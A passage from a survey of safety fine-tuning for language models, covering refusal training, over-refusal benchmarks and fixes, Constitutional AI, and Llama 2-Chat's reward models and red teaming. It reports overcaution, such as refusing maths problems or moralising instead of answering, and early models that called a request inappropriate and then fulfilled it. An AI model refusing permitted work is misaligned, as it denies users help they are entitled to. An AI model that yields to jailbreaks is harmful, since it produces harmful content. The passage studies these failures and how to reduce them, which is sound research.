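| I-PhysicalSafety | 100 | Instructions to justify dangerous everyday advice, each with a safe twin |
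| XSTest (early version) | 50 | Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones |
| I-Alpaca | 50 | Ordinary instructions kept out of training |

The main judge was a small language model trained on people's 0-to-4 ratings of how harmful a conversation was. The second was OpenAI's moderation service. Two of the researchers also compared pairs of answers without knowing which model had written each one.

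With no safety examples in its training data, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions. Adding as few as 100 safety examples, about 0.5% of the training data, lowered harm scores, and adding 500 to 1,000 lowered them substantially. With 500, the average harm score on the malicious instructions was 1.22, so the model still gave some harmful answers.

The absolute scores warrant some caution because the main judge, which was trained only on conversations about harmful topics, also rated good answers to ordinary instructions as harmful. Bianchi and colleagues trained a second version with 2,000 helpful examples marked as harmless, which corrected this mistake and showed the same fall in harm. OpenAI's service might favour answers copied from an OpenAI model, but the human comparisons showed the same trend.

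The wording of the refusals mattered too. MPT-7B-Chat, which was trained partly on HH-RLHF, scored 1.65 on the malicious instructions. It often replied that it didn't understand the question instead of refusing, and that reply is common in HH-RLHF.

General ability barely changed. In the table below, the first three benchmarks are question-answering tests scored by accuracy. The last column is the share of 300 AlpacaEval requests on which ChatGPT chose the model's answer over one from text-davinci-003.

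| Safety examples | Share of training data | BoolQ | OpenBookQA | PIQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 77.2 | 34.8 | 79.7 | 30.2 |
| 100 | 0.5% | 76.9 | 34.2 | 79.7 | 31.2 |
| 300 | 1.5% | 77.2 | 34.6 | 79.7 | 31.8 |
| 500 | 2.4% | 77.1 | 34.8 | 79.5 | 34.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 77.2 | 35.2 | 79.3 | 30.8 |
| 1,500 | 7.0% | 77.3 | 34.6 | 79.8 | 33.5 |
| 2,000 | 9.1% | 77.1 | 34.6 | 79.3 | 33.0 |

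With only 300 requests, a win rate near 32% has a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points, so the differences in the last column could easily be due to chance.

The phrasing of the training prompts affected what the models learned. Models trained on the original questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on instructions made from those questions. Training on an even mix of the two gave safer answers than training on questions alone. A developer who collects only "How do I...?" prompts may therefore get a model that still complies with harmful requests phrased as "Write a guide to...".

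Another test changed how the requests were phrased. Even the model trained without safety examples gave safe answers to questions that began "Do you think that" and continued with a hateful claim, but it complied when told to write an argument for the same kind of claim. The model could apparently identify such claims as objectionable but hadn't learned to refuse an instruction for that reason.

Lu and colleagues repeated the recipe on newer base models, with 20,000 Alpaca instructions and 1,000 refusals. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B gave safe answers to 95% of 938 harmful prompts, Llama 3 8B to 93%, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B to 72%. Nearly all the prompts in both studies were direct requests. Bianchi and colleagues expected skilled attackers to still find ways to jailbreak their models.

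### Safe answers from written principles

Bianchi and colleagues needed few human-written answers because GPT-3.5-turbo could already refuse. Two other methods have a model write safe answers using a short list of principles.

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic described one of them in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They began with an assistant that they had trained with RLHF to be helpful but not to be harmless. Its supervised stage works as follows:

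1. The assistant answers a harmful prompt, often harmfully.
2. The researchers' program asks it to criticise its answer in the light of one principle, drawn at random from a list of 16.
3. The program asks it to rewrite the answer to remove the problem.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, with a newly drawn principle each time.

The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the harmful prompts paired with the revised answers, leaving out the critiques. They mixed in helpful answers to ordinary requests to keep the model useful. People wrote the principles, some worked examples of critiques and many of the harmful prompts, but nobody had to write or label safe answers. In a later stage, a model judged which of two answers was less harmful, and these judgements were used as preference data.

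*Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced SelfAlign, which starts from a base model instead of a trained assistant, and applied it to LLaMA 65B. The base model first writes a large set of prompts, much as GPT-3 did in Self-Instruct, with an extra round on topics where a language model is likely to go wrong. It then answers each prompt with a guiding text placed before it. This text contains 16 principles and five worked examples, each with brief reasoning about which principles apply.

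The researchers then use context distillation. They fine-tune the base model on the prompts and answers with the guiding text removed, so that it learns to answer this way without the text. A final round makes the answers longer and more detailed. The whole procedure used fewer than 300 lines of human writing.

The main practical difference is that Constitutional AI uses its principles to correct a bad answer, while SelfAlign uses them to get a good answer the first time. SelfAlign therefore depends on how well a base model can apply principles it has only just read. But it comes closer than Alpaca, Bianchi's recipe or Constitutional AI to training on examples alone, because a preference-trained assistant wrote the answers in those three.

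### Why refusals spread to harmless requests

As Bianchi and colleagues added safety examples, LLaMA 7B also began to refuse harmless requests. With 2,000 examples, it gave over-cautious replies to more than half of the 50 harmless prompts in their test.

Those prompts came from an early version of *XSTest* (2023), a test suite by Paul Röttger and colleagues, Bianchi among them. The full version has 250 safe prompts of ten types. Some use a violent word in a harmless sense, as in "kill time" or "shoot a photo". Others name a harmless target, such as weeds, or ask about discrimination against a group that can't suffer it, such as black olives. *XSTest* measures over-refusal as the share of safe prompts that a model refuses. It also has 200 unsafe prompts for contrast, since a model that never refused anything would score perfectly on the safe ones.

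*XSTest* attributes over-refusal to "lexical overfitting", in which models react too strongly to particular words. The reactions can be erratic, as when one configuration of Llama 2 explained how to blow up a balloon while another called the question "not meaningful" and declined to answer. Changing the system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, affected over-refusal but didn't reliably fix it.

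Harmless phrases, as well as violent words, can teach a model to refuse too much. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out that a harmful training prompt also contains a lot of harmless text. For example, a request for help with a fake testimonial video includes "Can you help me" and "create a video". The supervised loss makes refusal more likely given the whole prompt, without identifying "fake" as the reason.

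To test this, they had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training prompt so as to remove the harm and keep everything else. A prompt about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about retrieving documents from it legally. GPT-4o then had to answer each rewrite, as a check that it really was harmless. The researchers fine-tuned an "uncensored" Llama 3 8B, a version altered to refuse very little, with the loss

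loss = α × loss on refusals + (1 − α) × loss on helpful answers

Before this training, the model refused 3.63% of the harmless rewrites. After training on refusals alone (α = 1), it refused all of them. When helpful answers to harmless prompts carried 80% of the weight (α = 0.2), it still refused 71%. The refusal rate fell to 45% on looser rewrites, which dropped details such as the filing cabinet. The model was more likely to refuse a harmless prompt the closer it was to the harmful training data.

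Lu and colleagues give a mathematical account of the same effect. Let g be the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal, which is the direction in which the model's weights would have to move to make that refusal more likely. One small training step on a harmful prompt, with learning rate η, moves the weights by η × g(harmful). To a first approximation, the effect on a harmless prompt is

change in log p(refusal | harmless prompt) ≈ η × g(harmful) · g(harmless)

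where the dot is the inner product of the two gradients. If they point in similar directions, the product is positive and refusal becomes more likely for both prompts. If they are perpendicular, the harmless prompt is unaffected.

The researchers estimated this similarity for the first token of the answer, using 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless lookalikes and 25 ordinary instructions. The similarity between the harmful prompts and the lookalikes was high throughout fine-tuning, so learning to refuse did little to separate the two groups. Refusals also became more likely for some ordinary requests. The probability that Qwen2.5-1.5B would refuse a question about how hurricanes form rose to about 10% during the early and middle parts of training, though its normal answer remained more likely.

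Measured over-refusal also depends heavily on the benchmark. After training on Bianchi's recipe, Qwen2.5-7B answered 87% of the harmless prompts in OKTest but only 34% of those in OR-Bench, a larger set that a language model generated from words associated with harm.

### DPO and reinforcement learning also cause over-refusal

Any training method that makes refusals more likely on harmful prompts can also make them more likely on similar harmless ones, so the gradient argument doesn't depend on imitation.

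Cherednichenko and Klypa further trained their eight Alpaca-tuned models on PKU-SafeRLHF, a public set of preference pairs about safety. They compared DPO with their own method, Suan, and with identity preference optimisation (IPO), which aims for a fixed gap between the chosen and rejected answers instead of an ever larger one. The table gives averages over the eight models.

| Training | Harmful answers on HarmBench | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | Harmless OR-Bench prompts refused |
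|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 29% | 7% | 7% |
| Fine-tuned on Alpaca | 40% | 4% | 2% |
| Alpaca, then DPO | 5% | 25% | 32% |
| Alpaca, then IPO | 26% | 7% | 4% |
| Alpaca, then Suan | 12% | 7% | 4% |

DPO made all eight models refuse more harmless prompts. On XSTest, they refused between 13.6% and 37.4% of these prompts after DPO, compared with 2.7% to 6.7% before. The supervised training before DPO included no safety examples and did little to teach refusal, so the comparison doesn't show that DPO is worse than supervised safety training.

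Suan is designed to stop the model from drifting too far from its reference. DPO treats log-probability changes of +2 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one the same as changes of −1 and −6, since the margin is 5 either way. Suan adds a penalty for each answer separately:

penalty = log cosh( ½ × log( p(answer) / q(answer) ) )

This penalty is zero when the model gives the answer the same probability as the reference does, and it grows as the probability rises or falls from there. The two cases above have total penalties of 1.29 and 2.43, so Suan favours the first. In a test on Gemma 2, the probability of the chosen answers fell sharply under DPO, and Suan largely prevented this drop. However, some of the improvement in over-refusal came with a loss of safety, since the models gave more than twice as many harmful answers on HarmBench as after DPO.

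For a closer comparison of imitation and reinforcement learning, Xue and colleagues trained two versions of the uncensored Llama 3 on the same harmful prompts and Alpaca data, one with supervised refusals and the other with reinforcement learning, where a fixed rule checked whether an answer was harmful. Before training, the model refused 10% of the harmless prompts in JailbreakBench. Supervised training raised this to 96%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 67%. Both versions refused nearly all of the hardest OR-Bench prompts.

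The largest difference was on prompts unrelated to safety. The supervised model refused 96% of a set of school maths problems, while the reinforcement-learning model refused none. The reinforcement-learning model was also somewhat less safe, giving harmful answers to 8% of the requests in SORRY-Bench, against 1% for the supervised model. The researchers counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which is a rough measure, but it is not rough enough to explain a gap of 96 points on maths problems. The gap suggests that imitation can spread refusals more widely when the data is poorly balanced.

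### Teaching the difference between harmful and similar

Xue and colleagues changed only the harmless part of the training data, replacing about 22,000 Alpaca examples with 248 harmless rewrites of the harmful prompts, each with a helpful answer. The supervised model's refusal rate fell from 96% to 1% on the maths problems and from nearly 100% to 59% on the hardest OR-Bench prompts, but its rate of harmful answers on SORRY-Bench rose from 1% to 8%.

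Over-refusal remained well above its level before safety training, when the model had refused only 17% of those OR-Bench prompts. But a few hundred well-chosen examples reduced it far more than thousands of general ones did. It also mattered how closely the examples resembled the harmful prompts. When the researchers trained the model on looser rewrites, refusals on a set of ordinary user requests rose from 21% to 60%, while harmful answers became slightly rarer.

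Lu and colleagues instead try to separate harmful prompts from safe lookalikes before the model learns to refuse. Their method, discernment via contrastive refinement (DCR), adds a training stage before Bianchi's recipe. This stage uses 500 harmful prompts and the 250 safe prompts from XSTest, without answers. At a middle layer, training pulls together the internal representations of prompts from the same group and pushes apart those from different groups, giving the most weight to the pairs that are hardest to separate. The later layers stay frozen. The researchers proved that, under certain assumptions, the similarity of these representations limits the similarity of the gradients, so moving the representations apart should make refusals less likely to spread to safe prompts.

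They also tested the simpler option of adding the XSTest prompts to the fine-tuning data. Both approaches used XSTest for training, so OR-Bench is a fairer test. The last column of the table shows how often GPT-4o-mini preferred a model's answers to those of the model trained with Bianchi's recipe alone, so 50% means no difference.

| Base model | Training | OR-Bench prompts answered | Safe answers to harmful prompts | Answer preferred |
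|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Bianchi's recipe | 72% | 72% | 50% |
| | With XSTest prompts added | 69% | 77% | 50% |
| | With DCR first | 83% | 81% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Bianchi's recipe | 34% | 95% | 50% |
| | With XSTest prompts added | 53% | 95% | 50% |
| | With DCR first | 71% | 94% | 46% |
| Llama 3 8B | Bianchi's recipe | 59% | 93% | 50% |
| | With XSTest prompts added | 59% | 91% | 50% |
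| | With DCR first | 85% | 91% | 46% |

DCR greatly reduced over-refusal with little loss of safety. However, the two larger models' answers got worse, and Llama 3 8B's accuracy on OpenBookQA fell from 45% to 39%. Only a small additional loss term protects the model's existing knowledge during the contrastive stage.

A third approach works on the gradients directly. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked why models refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, even when the training data includes correct, helpful answers to them. They found that the gradients from harmful examples are very similar to one another, perhaps because refusals are repetitive, and therefore add up along a few directions. The gradients from the harmless lookalikes are more scattered, so their combined influence is weaker.

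Their method, GOAL, identifies the ten main directions of the harmful gradients and removes them from the update for each lookalike:

new gradient = g − Pg

where Pg is the part of g that lies along those ten directions. In two dimensions, if refusal lay along the first axis, a gradient of (3, 4) would become (0, 4). The harmful examples keep their full gradients, so the model still learns to refuse them. GOAL also has a contrastive loss, similar in purpose to the one in DCR but applied at the final layer during fine-tuning.

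Chen and colleagues took chat models that had already gone through safety training and trained them further on 200 harmful prompts, 200 ordinary ones and 100 harmless ones that looked harmful. Llama-2-7B-Chat originally answered 26% of the hardest OR-Bench prompts. Plain supervised fine-tuning on the 500 examples raised this to 66%, and GOAL raised it to 77%. On XSTest, the model originally answered 80% of prompts, compared with 90% after plain fine-tuning and 95% with GOAL. In all three cases, it safely handled 96% of harmful JailbreakBench requests.

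Better data therefore accounted for most of the improvement and GOAL added less, though not for every model. For Gemma-7B-it, plain fine-tuning lowered the OR-Bench figure from 62% to 58%, while GOAL raised it to 70%. The researchers also retrained DCR on their data, and it beat plain fine-tuning in only 7 of 15 comparisons across three models and five benchmarks. They started from chat models rather than base models and used far fewer examples than Lu and colleagues, so both results may be right.

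All these methods still minimise an average loss, which can hide serious failures on individual prompts. Suppose a model refuses four harmful requests with probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.2. The average is 0.79, which would satisfy a requirement of 0.75, but the model would usually answer the fourth request. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, therefore set limits for each prompt separately. Training keeps the model as close as possible to a helpful reference model, subject to two conditions:

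p(refusal | prompt) ≥ a minimum, for every harmful prompt

p(refusal | prompt) ≤ a maximum, for every harmless prompt

Each training example has a weight that rises while the model breaks that example's limit and falls once the model meets it, so training concentrates on the difficult cases. A few mislabelled or unusual examples could make the limits impossible to meet, so a relaxed version allows exceptions but penalizes them.

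The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA that had already learned to follow instructions from 1,000 long Alpaca examples. With separate limits, the model refused all the harmful prompts in a held-out test, and its AlpacaEval win rate fell by 5%. Methods that reached the same refusal rate with average limits or other losses lowered the win rate by 9%. In the worst 5% of test cases, the average violation was 0.09 with separate limits and 0.31 with a limit only on the average.

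On a second set of harmful prompts, a classifier judged 96% of the model's answers harmless, compared with 60% to 77% for two relaxed versions that stayed closer to the helpful model. The harmless prompts in training were ordinary Alpaca instructions, not ones that resemble harmful requests, so these results are better evidence about preserving general helpfulness than about avoiding the mistakes XSTest measures.

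## How did Llama 2-Chat combine safety examples with preference training?

The safety experiments described so far used between a hundred and a few thousand refusals, mostly from other models. Meta first trained Llama 2-Chat (2023) on a few thousand safety examples written by people, then used preferences in several further rounds of training. Touvron and colleagues describe each step, and most use the supervised loss.

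| Stage | Who writes the training answers | How preferences enter |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Paid annotators | They don't |
| Rejection sampling fine-tuning | The largest chat model | Reward models pick the best of several answers |
| PPO | The model in training | Reward models score every answer |
| Safety context distillation | The chat model, with a safety text in its prompt | The safety reward model rejects answers that are no improvement |

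### The supervised stage

Meta began with public instruction data from the Flan 2022 collection, but the team found that much of the public data lacked variety and quality, especially for dialogue. It set aside millions of public examples and used several thousand that annotators wrote for the purpose. Touvron and colleagues report that this improved results notably, but they give no figures. They stopped at 27,540 annotations, many more than LIMA's 1,000. Their reasoning was similar to LIMA's, that a limited set of good examples can be enough.

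Annotators had to pass four tests, which covered language skills, judgement of sensitive topics, ranking answers and writing them. Reviewers then checked their work. When a prompt could lead to a problematic answer, annotators were to put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. OpenAI had told its InstructGPT contractors to put helpfulness first.

The team trained the model for two passes over the data, compared with 16 for InstructGPT's supervised model. The learning rate started at 0.00002 and fell along a cosine curve. Each batch had 64 sequences of 4,096 tokens, which the team filled by joining prompts and answers end to end.

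The safety examples went into the same training. Annotators wrote a prompt they thought might produce an unsafe answer, then wrote the answer the model should give. The prompts covered crime, hateful or harmful behaviour, and advice that needs a qualified professional, such as a doctor or lawyer. A good answer dealt with any immediate danger, explained the risks and, where possible, gave further information, so it was meant to be more useful than a bare refusal.

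### Why Meta moved from demonstrations to preferences

After collecting a few thousand safety demonstrations, Meta switched entirely to RLHF for safety. One reason was that the supervised model already wrote about as well as the annotators, so paying people to write more answers looked like a poor use of money. When the team compared 180 human-written answers with the model's own, the model's were often competitive. Its safe answers were often more detailed than the average annotator's.

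Touvron and colleagues also argue more generally for training on preferences, although many of them had initially preferred supervised annotation for its denser training signal. Annotators differ in how well they write, so a model that imitates them all also learns from their worst answers, and even the best annotators' skill limits what it can learn by imitation. Comparing two answers is easier than writing one, and people can recognise an answer that is better than any they could have written.

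An earlier Anthropic study, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), gives the argument some support. The researchers hired professional writers to compose an assistant's side of conversations. Crowdworkers preferred an RLHF model's answers to the writers' answers about 57% of the time, though the researchers warned that this result might not hold for real tasks.

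Meta's annotators also disagreed when judging which of two models was more helpful. Their agreement was between 0.37 and 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It was lowest when the two models were about equally good, which is also when fine judgements matter most.

The ceiling, moreover, comes from the people who write the answers, not from the supervised loss. Rejection sampling fine-tuning uses the same loss but can exceed the annotators' level because the model generates the answers. The argument also concerns writing quality, and a plain refusal takes little skill to write, so annotators' greater skill at judging answers is only a weak reason to expect refusals that hold up under attack.

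### Two reward models

To collect preferences, Meta had annotators write a prompt and choose between answers from two versions of the model. They marked their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. Meta gathered 1,418,091 of these comparisons in 14 weekly batches and added about 1.5 million from public datasets. Each new batch used answers from recent versions of Llama 2-Chat to keep the reward models accurate as the chat model changed.

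For safety comparisons, annotators also recorded whether each answer was safe. Meta left out pairs in which the annotator preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one. In 18% of the remaining pairs only the preferred answer was safe, in 47% both were, and in 35% neither was.

In over a third of the safety data, even the better answer was unsafe, so a comparison could only teach the reward model which answer was less bad. Meta added a loss term that used the safety labels directly. With this term, the reward model scored 90% of unsafe answers below 0.5, up from 73%.

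Meta trained one reward model for safety and another for helpfulness because the two goals can conflict. Bai and colleagues had found that a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance on harmlessness comparisons, and vice versa. They addressed this by training one model on both kinds of data, which worked better for larger models. In one of Meta's examples, a detailed answer about how fraudsters set up a Ponzi scheme scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety. In another, a refusal to help a car dealer cheat customers scored 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety.

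Both reward models started from chat model checkpoints, so that they would have the same knowledge as the model they were scoring. Otherwise a reward model might favour invented facts that it couldn't recognise as false. Meta also changed the usual loss to make use of the strength of each preference:

reward-model loss = − log σ( score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer − margin )

The margin is larger when the annotator saw a clearer difference between the two answers. If the chosen answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the loss is 0.31 without a margin. With a margin of 1, which one version used for pairs rated "significantly better", the loss is 0.69, so training pushes the two scores further apart. The margin raised average accuracy on helpfulness comparisons only slightly, from 62.5% to 63.0%.

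The final safety reward model matched annotators' preferences on 64.5% of safety comparisons. The rate ranged from 94.3% when one answer was significantly better to 55.3% when the two were nearly equal. The reward model was therefore reliable on clear cases, which probably matter most for preventing serious harm.

### Rejection sampling, then PPO

Meta used these reward models to train five successive versions of the chat model, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Up to V4 it used only rejection sampling fine-tuning. After that, it ran PPO on the model that rejection sampling had produced.

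Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated answers for rejection sampling. The smaller chat models were trained on the selected answers, much as Alpaca had been trained on answers from text-davinci-003. This part of their RLHF was therefore imitation of another model's text, although that text had been selected using preferences.

Rejection sampling also caused some forgetting. Meta trained each version up to V3 only on answers from the version before it, and V3 was worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming poems. Meta fixed this by adding the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data.

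PPO needs a single score for each answer, so Meta combined the two reward models with a simple rule:

score = safety score, if the prompt has a safety tag or the safety score is below 0.15

score = helpfulness score, in all other cases

This rule gives the Ponzi scheme answer a score of 0.21 if the prompt has a safety tag. Without the tag, the score is 0.98, because 0.21 is above the threshold. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers below the threshold were unsafe, but 45% of the unsafe answers scored above it, and for those the rule would use the safety score only if the prompt was tagged.

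As in InstructGPT, PPO included a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The penalty's weight, β, was 0.01 for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models and 0.005 for the larger ones. PPO ran for 200 to 400 iterations. Each iteration took about 330 seconds for the 70-billion-parameter model, so its full run took roughly 18 to 37 hours.

### Context distillation for difficult prompts

Meta used context distillation, as SelfAlign had, to improve answers to adversarial prompts, which are written to draw out unsafe behaviour. The guiding text was short and described the model as, for example, a responsible and safe assistant. This step was partly a quick way to get better initial answers, which RLHF could then improve further.

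Some of the safety texts outlined a good answer for a specific type of risk. Meta could match these outlines to prompts because annotators had already labelled the prompts by risk type. For misinformation, Meta instructed the model to correct the false claim, give evidence and point to reliable sources. These outlines raised safety scores more than a general safety text did.

Context distillation could also make answers worse. It led to more false refusals on ordinary prompts, so Meta used it only on adversarial ones. Even on those, it sometimes replaced a good answer with vague moralising. When a user asked whether an elephant represents the Republican Party because its members are fat and lazy, the model's original answer gave the symbol's origin in a nineteenth-century cartoon. With the safety text added to the prompt, the answer was a lecture about stereotypes that left out the history.

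Meta therefore used the safety reward model to score both the original and new answers, and kept the new one only if it scored higher. This mostly helped with prompts that the model had handled badly before. Because the filter measured only safety, it could still accept an answer that was slightly safer but much less useful.

A related method, Ghost Attention, taught the model to keep following an instruction throughout a conversation. Meta added the instruction to every user message when generating answers, then kept it only in the first message for training. Meta tested whether the model remembered details such as an assigned name or hobby. Without Ghost Attention, the model succeeded 10% of the time by turn 4 and never by turn 6. With it, the model succeeded every time up to turn 20, where the test ended.

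### What more safety data changed

Touvron and colleagues tested how the amount of safety data affects a model. They trained six models on the same set of about 0.9 million helpfulness samples, adding 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 0.1 million safety samples, and scored each model with their two reward models. As the safety data increased, average safety scores rose substantially and the lowest safety scores gradually disappeared. Average helpfulness stayed about the same.

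It is unclear which kind of training this experiment studied. The Llama 2 paper says the experiment varied the safety data "used in the RLHF stage". But it also says the researchers fine-tuned the pretrained model for two epochs using the procedure from the paper's supervised section, which describes supervised fine-tuning. The million samples are too many to be the 27,540 annotations, and the paper doesn't specify who or what wrote the answers. The answers may have come from the preference data or from rejection sampling.

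If the procedure was as stated, this is evidence that *supervised* training on more safety data makes a model safer. Either way, all six models had the same kind of training, so the experiment can't show that preference training is better than imitation.

A second experiment compared two intermediate versions of the chat model. Both went through RLHF, but only one was trained with adversarial prompts at that stage. That version scored higher on safety and similarly on helpfulness.

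Average helpfulness stayed stable, but some individual answers changed a lot. In one prompt, the user asked the model to play a woman who thinks pineapple on pizza is an abomination, and invited her out for a slice. When trained on half of the safety data, the model accepted in character and scored 0.81 for helpfulness. When trained on all of it, the model declined to discuss pizza in a professional setting and objected to the word "abomination". Its helpfulness score fell to 0.04, while its safety score rose from 0.44 to 0.70.

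To measure such mistakes, Meta trained a classifier to detect refusals and counted those based on irrelevant safety concerns. As the safety data increased, false refusals rose from 0.006% to 0.05% on ordinary helpfulness prompts, or from one case to eight. They rose from 15% to 27% on 210 borderline prompts, which were harmless but looked adversarial. One of these was a request for a recipe for Christmas crack, a sweet that the model mistook for a drug.

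The first figure suggests that most users would rarely meet a false refusal. The second is closer to the experience of someone whose ordinary work involves words like "bomb" or "crack".

### Red teaming and human ratings

Red teaming means trying to make a model behave badly to find its weaknesses. Meta organised a series of red-teaming exercises with more than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud, law and civil rights. Early versions of the chat model sometimes called a request inappropriate and then fulfilled it anyway. Meta used the conversations from these exercises to train later versions of the chat model and the reward models.

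Over several rounds of testing, the number of prompts that produced a violation fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per tester per hour for the 7-billion-parameter model. New candidate models also resisted an average of 90% of the prompts that had produced violations in earlier rounds.

This is the most direct evidence in the paper that Llama 2-Chat became harder to attack during development. But the training data, reward models and chat model all changed between rounds, so the fall from 1.8 to 0.45 measures the combined effect of all these changes. Touvron and colleagues also don't identify the first model in the series as purely supervised. The 90% figure is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Meta had trained on data from the same exercises.

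To compare Llama 2-Chat with other chat models, Meta collected about 2,000 adversarial prompts, of which 1,351 were single messages and 623 were longer conversations. Three annotators rated each answer from 1, a severe safety violation, to 5, safe and very helpful. An answer counted as a violation if at least two annotators gave it a 1 or 2. Agreement among annotators on Llama 2-Chat's answers was high, at 0.92.

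Llama 2-Chat's violation rate was similar to or lower than the other models' rates. ChatGPT and Falcon came next, followed by MPT and Vicuna. Falcon's rate was low partly because it usually replied in one or two sentences, which left less room for harm but also made it less helpful. Most models did worse in longer conversations than on single messages. Llama 2-Chat's violations were most common when it gave medical, financial or legal advice, sometimes because it left out a disclaimer.

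The researchers warn that their content standards probably favoured Llama 2-Chat, since they had trained it to meet those standards. The system prompts they list for their human evaluations may also have favoured it. Llama 2-Chat, ChatGPT and Falcon were instructed to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, while the prompts for MPT and Vicuna mentioned only qualities such as helpfulness, honesty and politeness. The models also differed in base model and training data, so their ranking is weak evidence of the effect of preference training.

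### Did RLHF make Llama 2-Chat more robust to jailbreaks?

When explaining the switch from demonstrations to preferences, Touvron and colleagues write that RLHF "may make the model more robust to jailbreak attempts". They support this by citing Bai and colleagues.

That study didn't compare RLHF with supervised safety training. Its models had no supervised stage with written demonstrations and went straight from context distillation, which the researchers likened to simple prompting, to reinforcement learning. The paper's section on "robustness" covers a different problem, whether a model in training can exploit errors in its reward model. The researchers split their preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a chat model to score well on the first reward model and checked its answers with the second. The two gave similar scores until about 150,000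 training samples, after which the first gave higher scores than the second.

Bai and colleagues found that models trained with RLHF for helpfulness alone were far easier to red-team than models trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness. This shows that RLHF doesn't protect a model by itself, and that the content of the preferences matters a great deal. Harmlessness training can also easily go too far. An earlier version of their model recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure at all.

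In a companion study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had 324 crowdworkers make 38,961 attempts to get harmful answers from four types of model, in sizes of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. The crowdworkers didn't know which model they were talking to.

| Type of model | Safety measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | Baseline |
| Prompted | 14 example conversations in the prompt, or context distillation from them | No harder to attack than the plain model |
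| Rejection sampling | A reward model picks the least harmful of 16 answers during use | Hardest to attack overall, often because it was evasive |
| RLHF | Reinforcement learning with the same reward model | Harder to attack as size increased |

Of the four types of model in the study, the prompted models were the closest to models that learned from examples, and they did badly. But none of the four had been fine-tuned on written safe answers to harmful prompts, so the study tested nothing equivalent to Llama 2's supervised stage.

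The RLHF result also depends on the measure. It appears when the reward model scores the worst answer in each conversation, but the RLHF models had been trained to score highly on that same reward model. Ganguli and colleagues found no clear trend with size when they used the crowdworkers' own ratings of their success, though those ratings were noisy, since reviewers often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded. The researchers also found attacks of their own that worked on the RLHF model and were missing from the crowdworkers' data.

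Meta could have tested its remark directly, because it had both supervised and RLHF versions of Llama 2-Chat. It compared them in three ways, none of which measures how often attacks succeed:

- It compared the answers of successive versions with ChatGPT's, on 1,586 safety prompts and 584 helpfulness prompts. By the judgement of Meta's reward models, Llama 2-Chat overtook ChatGPT on both after RLHF-V3. GPT-4 was a more neutral judge and preferred the final version more than 60% of the time.
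- It plotted reward-model scores for successive versions. The worst answers gradually disappeared as training moved from supervised fine-tuning to RLHF.
- It printed one pair of answers to a request for a scam email. An early supervised version wrote the email, and the final RLHF version refused.

These comparisons suggest that the later models gave safer answers, and Meta had also found that its reward models' scores rose with human ratings. But the scam email was a plain request with no attempt to get around a refusal, and a better average score doesn't measure how many attacks still work. The later versions had trained on many more adversarial prompts than the first supervised versions, as well as on red-team data and distilled answers. Even a lower attack success rate would therefore not have isolated the effect of RLHF.

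Independent researchers later tested the finished chat models with attacks. Meta released those models and the base models but not the supervised versions, so outside researchers could not use Meta's own checkpoints to make the missing comparison.

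## What do later recipes do with the supervised stage?

Meta paid annotators to write Llama 2-Chat's safety demonstrations. In later recipes, stronger models write most of the safety answers, the examples number in the tens of thousands, and two more stages of training usually follow. Some developers also train the model to write out its reasons before it refuses.

Meta trained its next generation of models, Llama 3 (2024), in six rounds, each with supervised fine-tuning, largely on model-written answers, followed by DPO instead of PPO. It found that smaller models needed a larger proportion of safety data than bigger ones, but it kept the training data private. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, publishes its data and intermediate checkpoints, which makes it easier to see how each stage affects safety.

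### Tülu 3

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, trained the base versions of Llama 3.1, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Their supervised data had 939,344 prompts, of which 110,983 (11.8%) came from three safety datasets:

- CoCoNot supplied 10,983 prompts. Some are unsafe, while others are incomplete, impossible to answer or based on the idea that the model is a person.
- WildJailbreak supplied 50,000 direct and adversarial prompts, some harmful and some harmless.
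- WildGuardMix supplied another 50,000. Its original answers came from a weaker model, so the team had GPT-4o write new ones.

Elsewhere the team generally kept existing answers written by people or leading models. As with Alpaca, much of the text the model learned to imitate therefore came from preference-trained models.

When the researchers retrained the 8B model without the safety datasets, its average safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7. Most other scores barely changed. MMLU, for example, went from 62.1 to 62.0, and school maths from 76.2 to 76.9. This agrees with Bianchi and colleagues' finding that safety examples do little harm to general ability, and extends it to over fifty times as many examples. The researchers also found that contrasting prompts like those in CoCoNot helped keep the model from refusing safe requests.

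For the preference training that came next, the team collected answers to each prompt from several models, including the supervised Tülu 3 model for some prompts. GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average became the chosen one, and the team drew the rejected one at random from those with lower averages. This produced 271,409 pairs for the 8B model and 334,302 for the 70B model.

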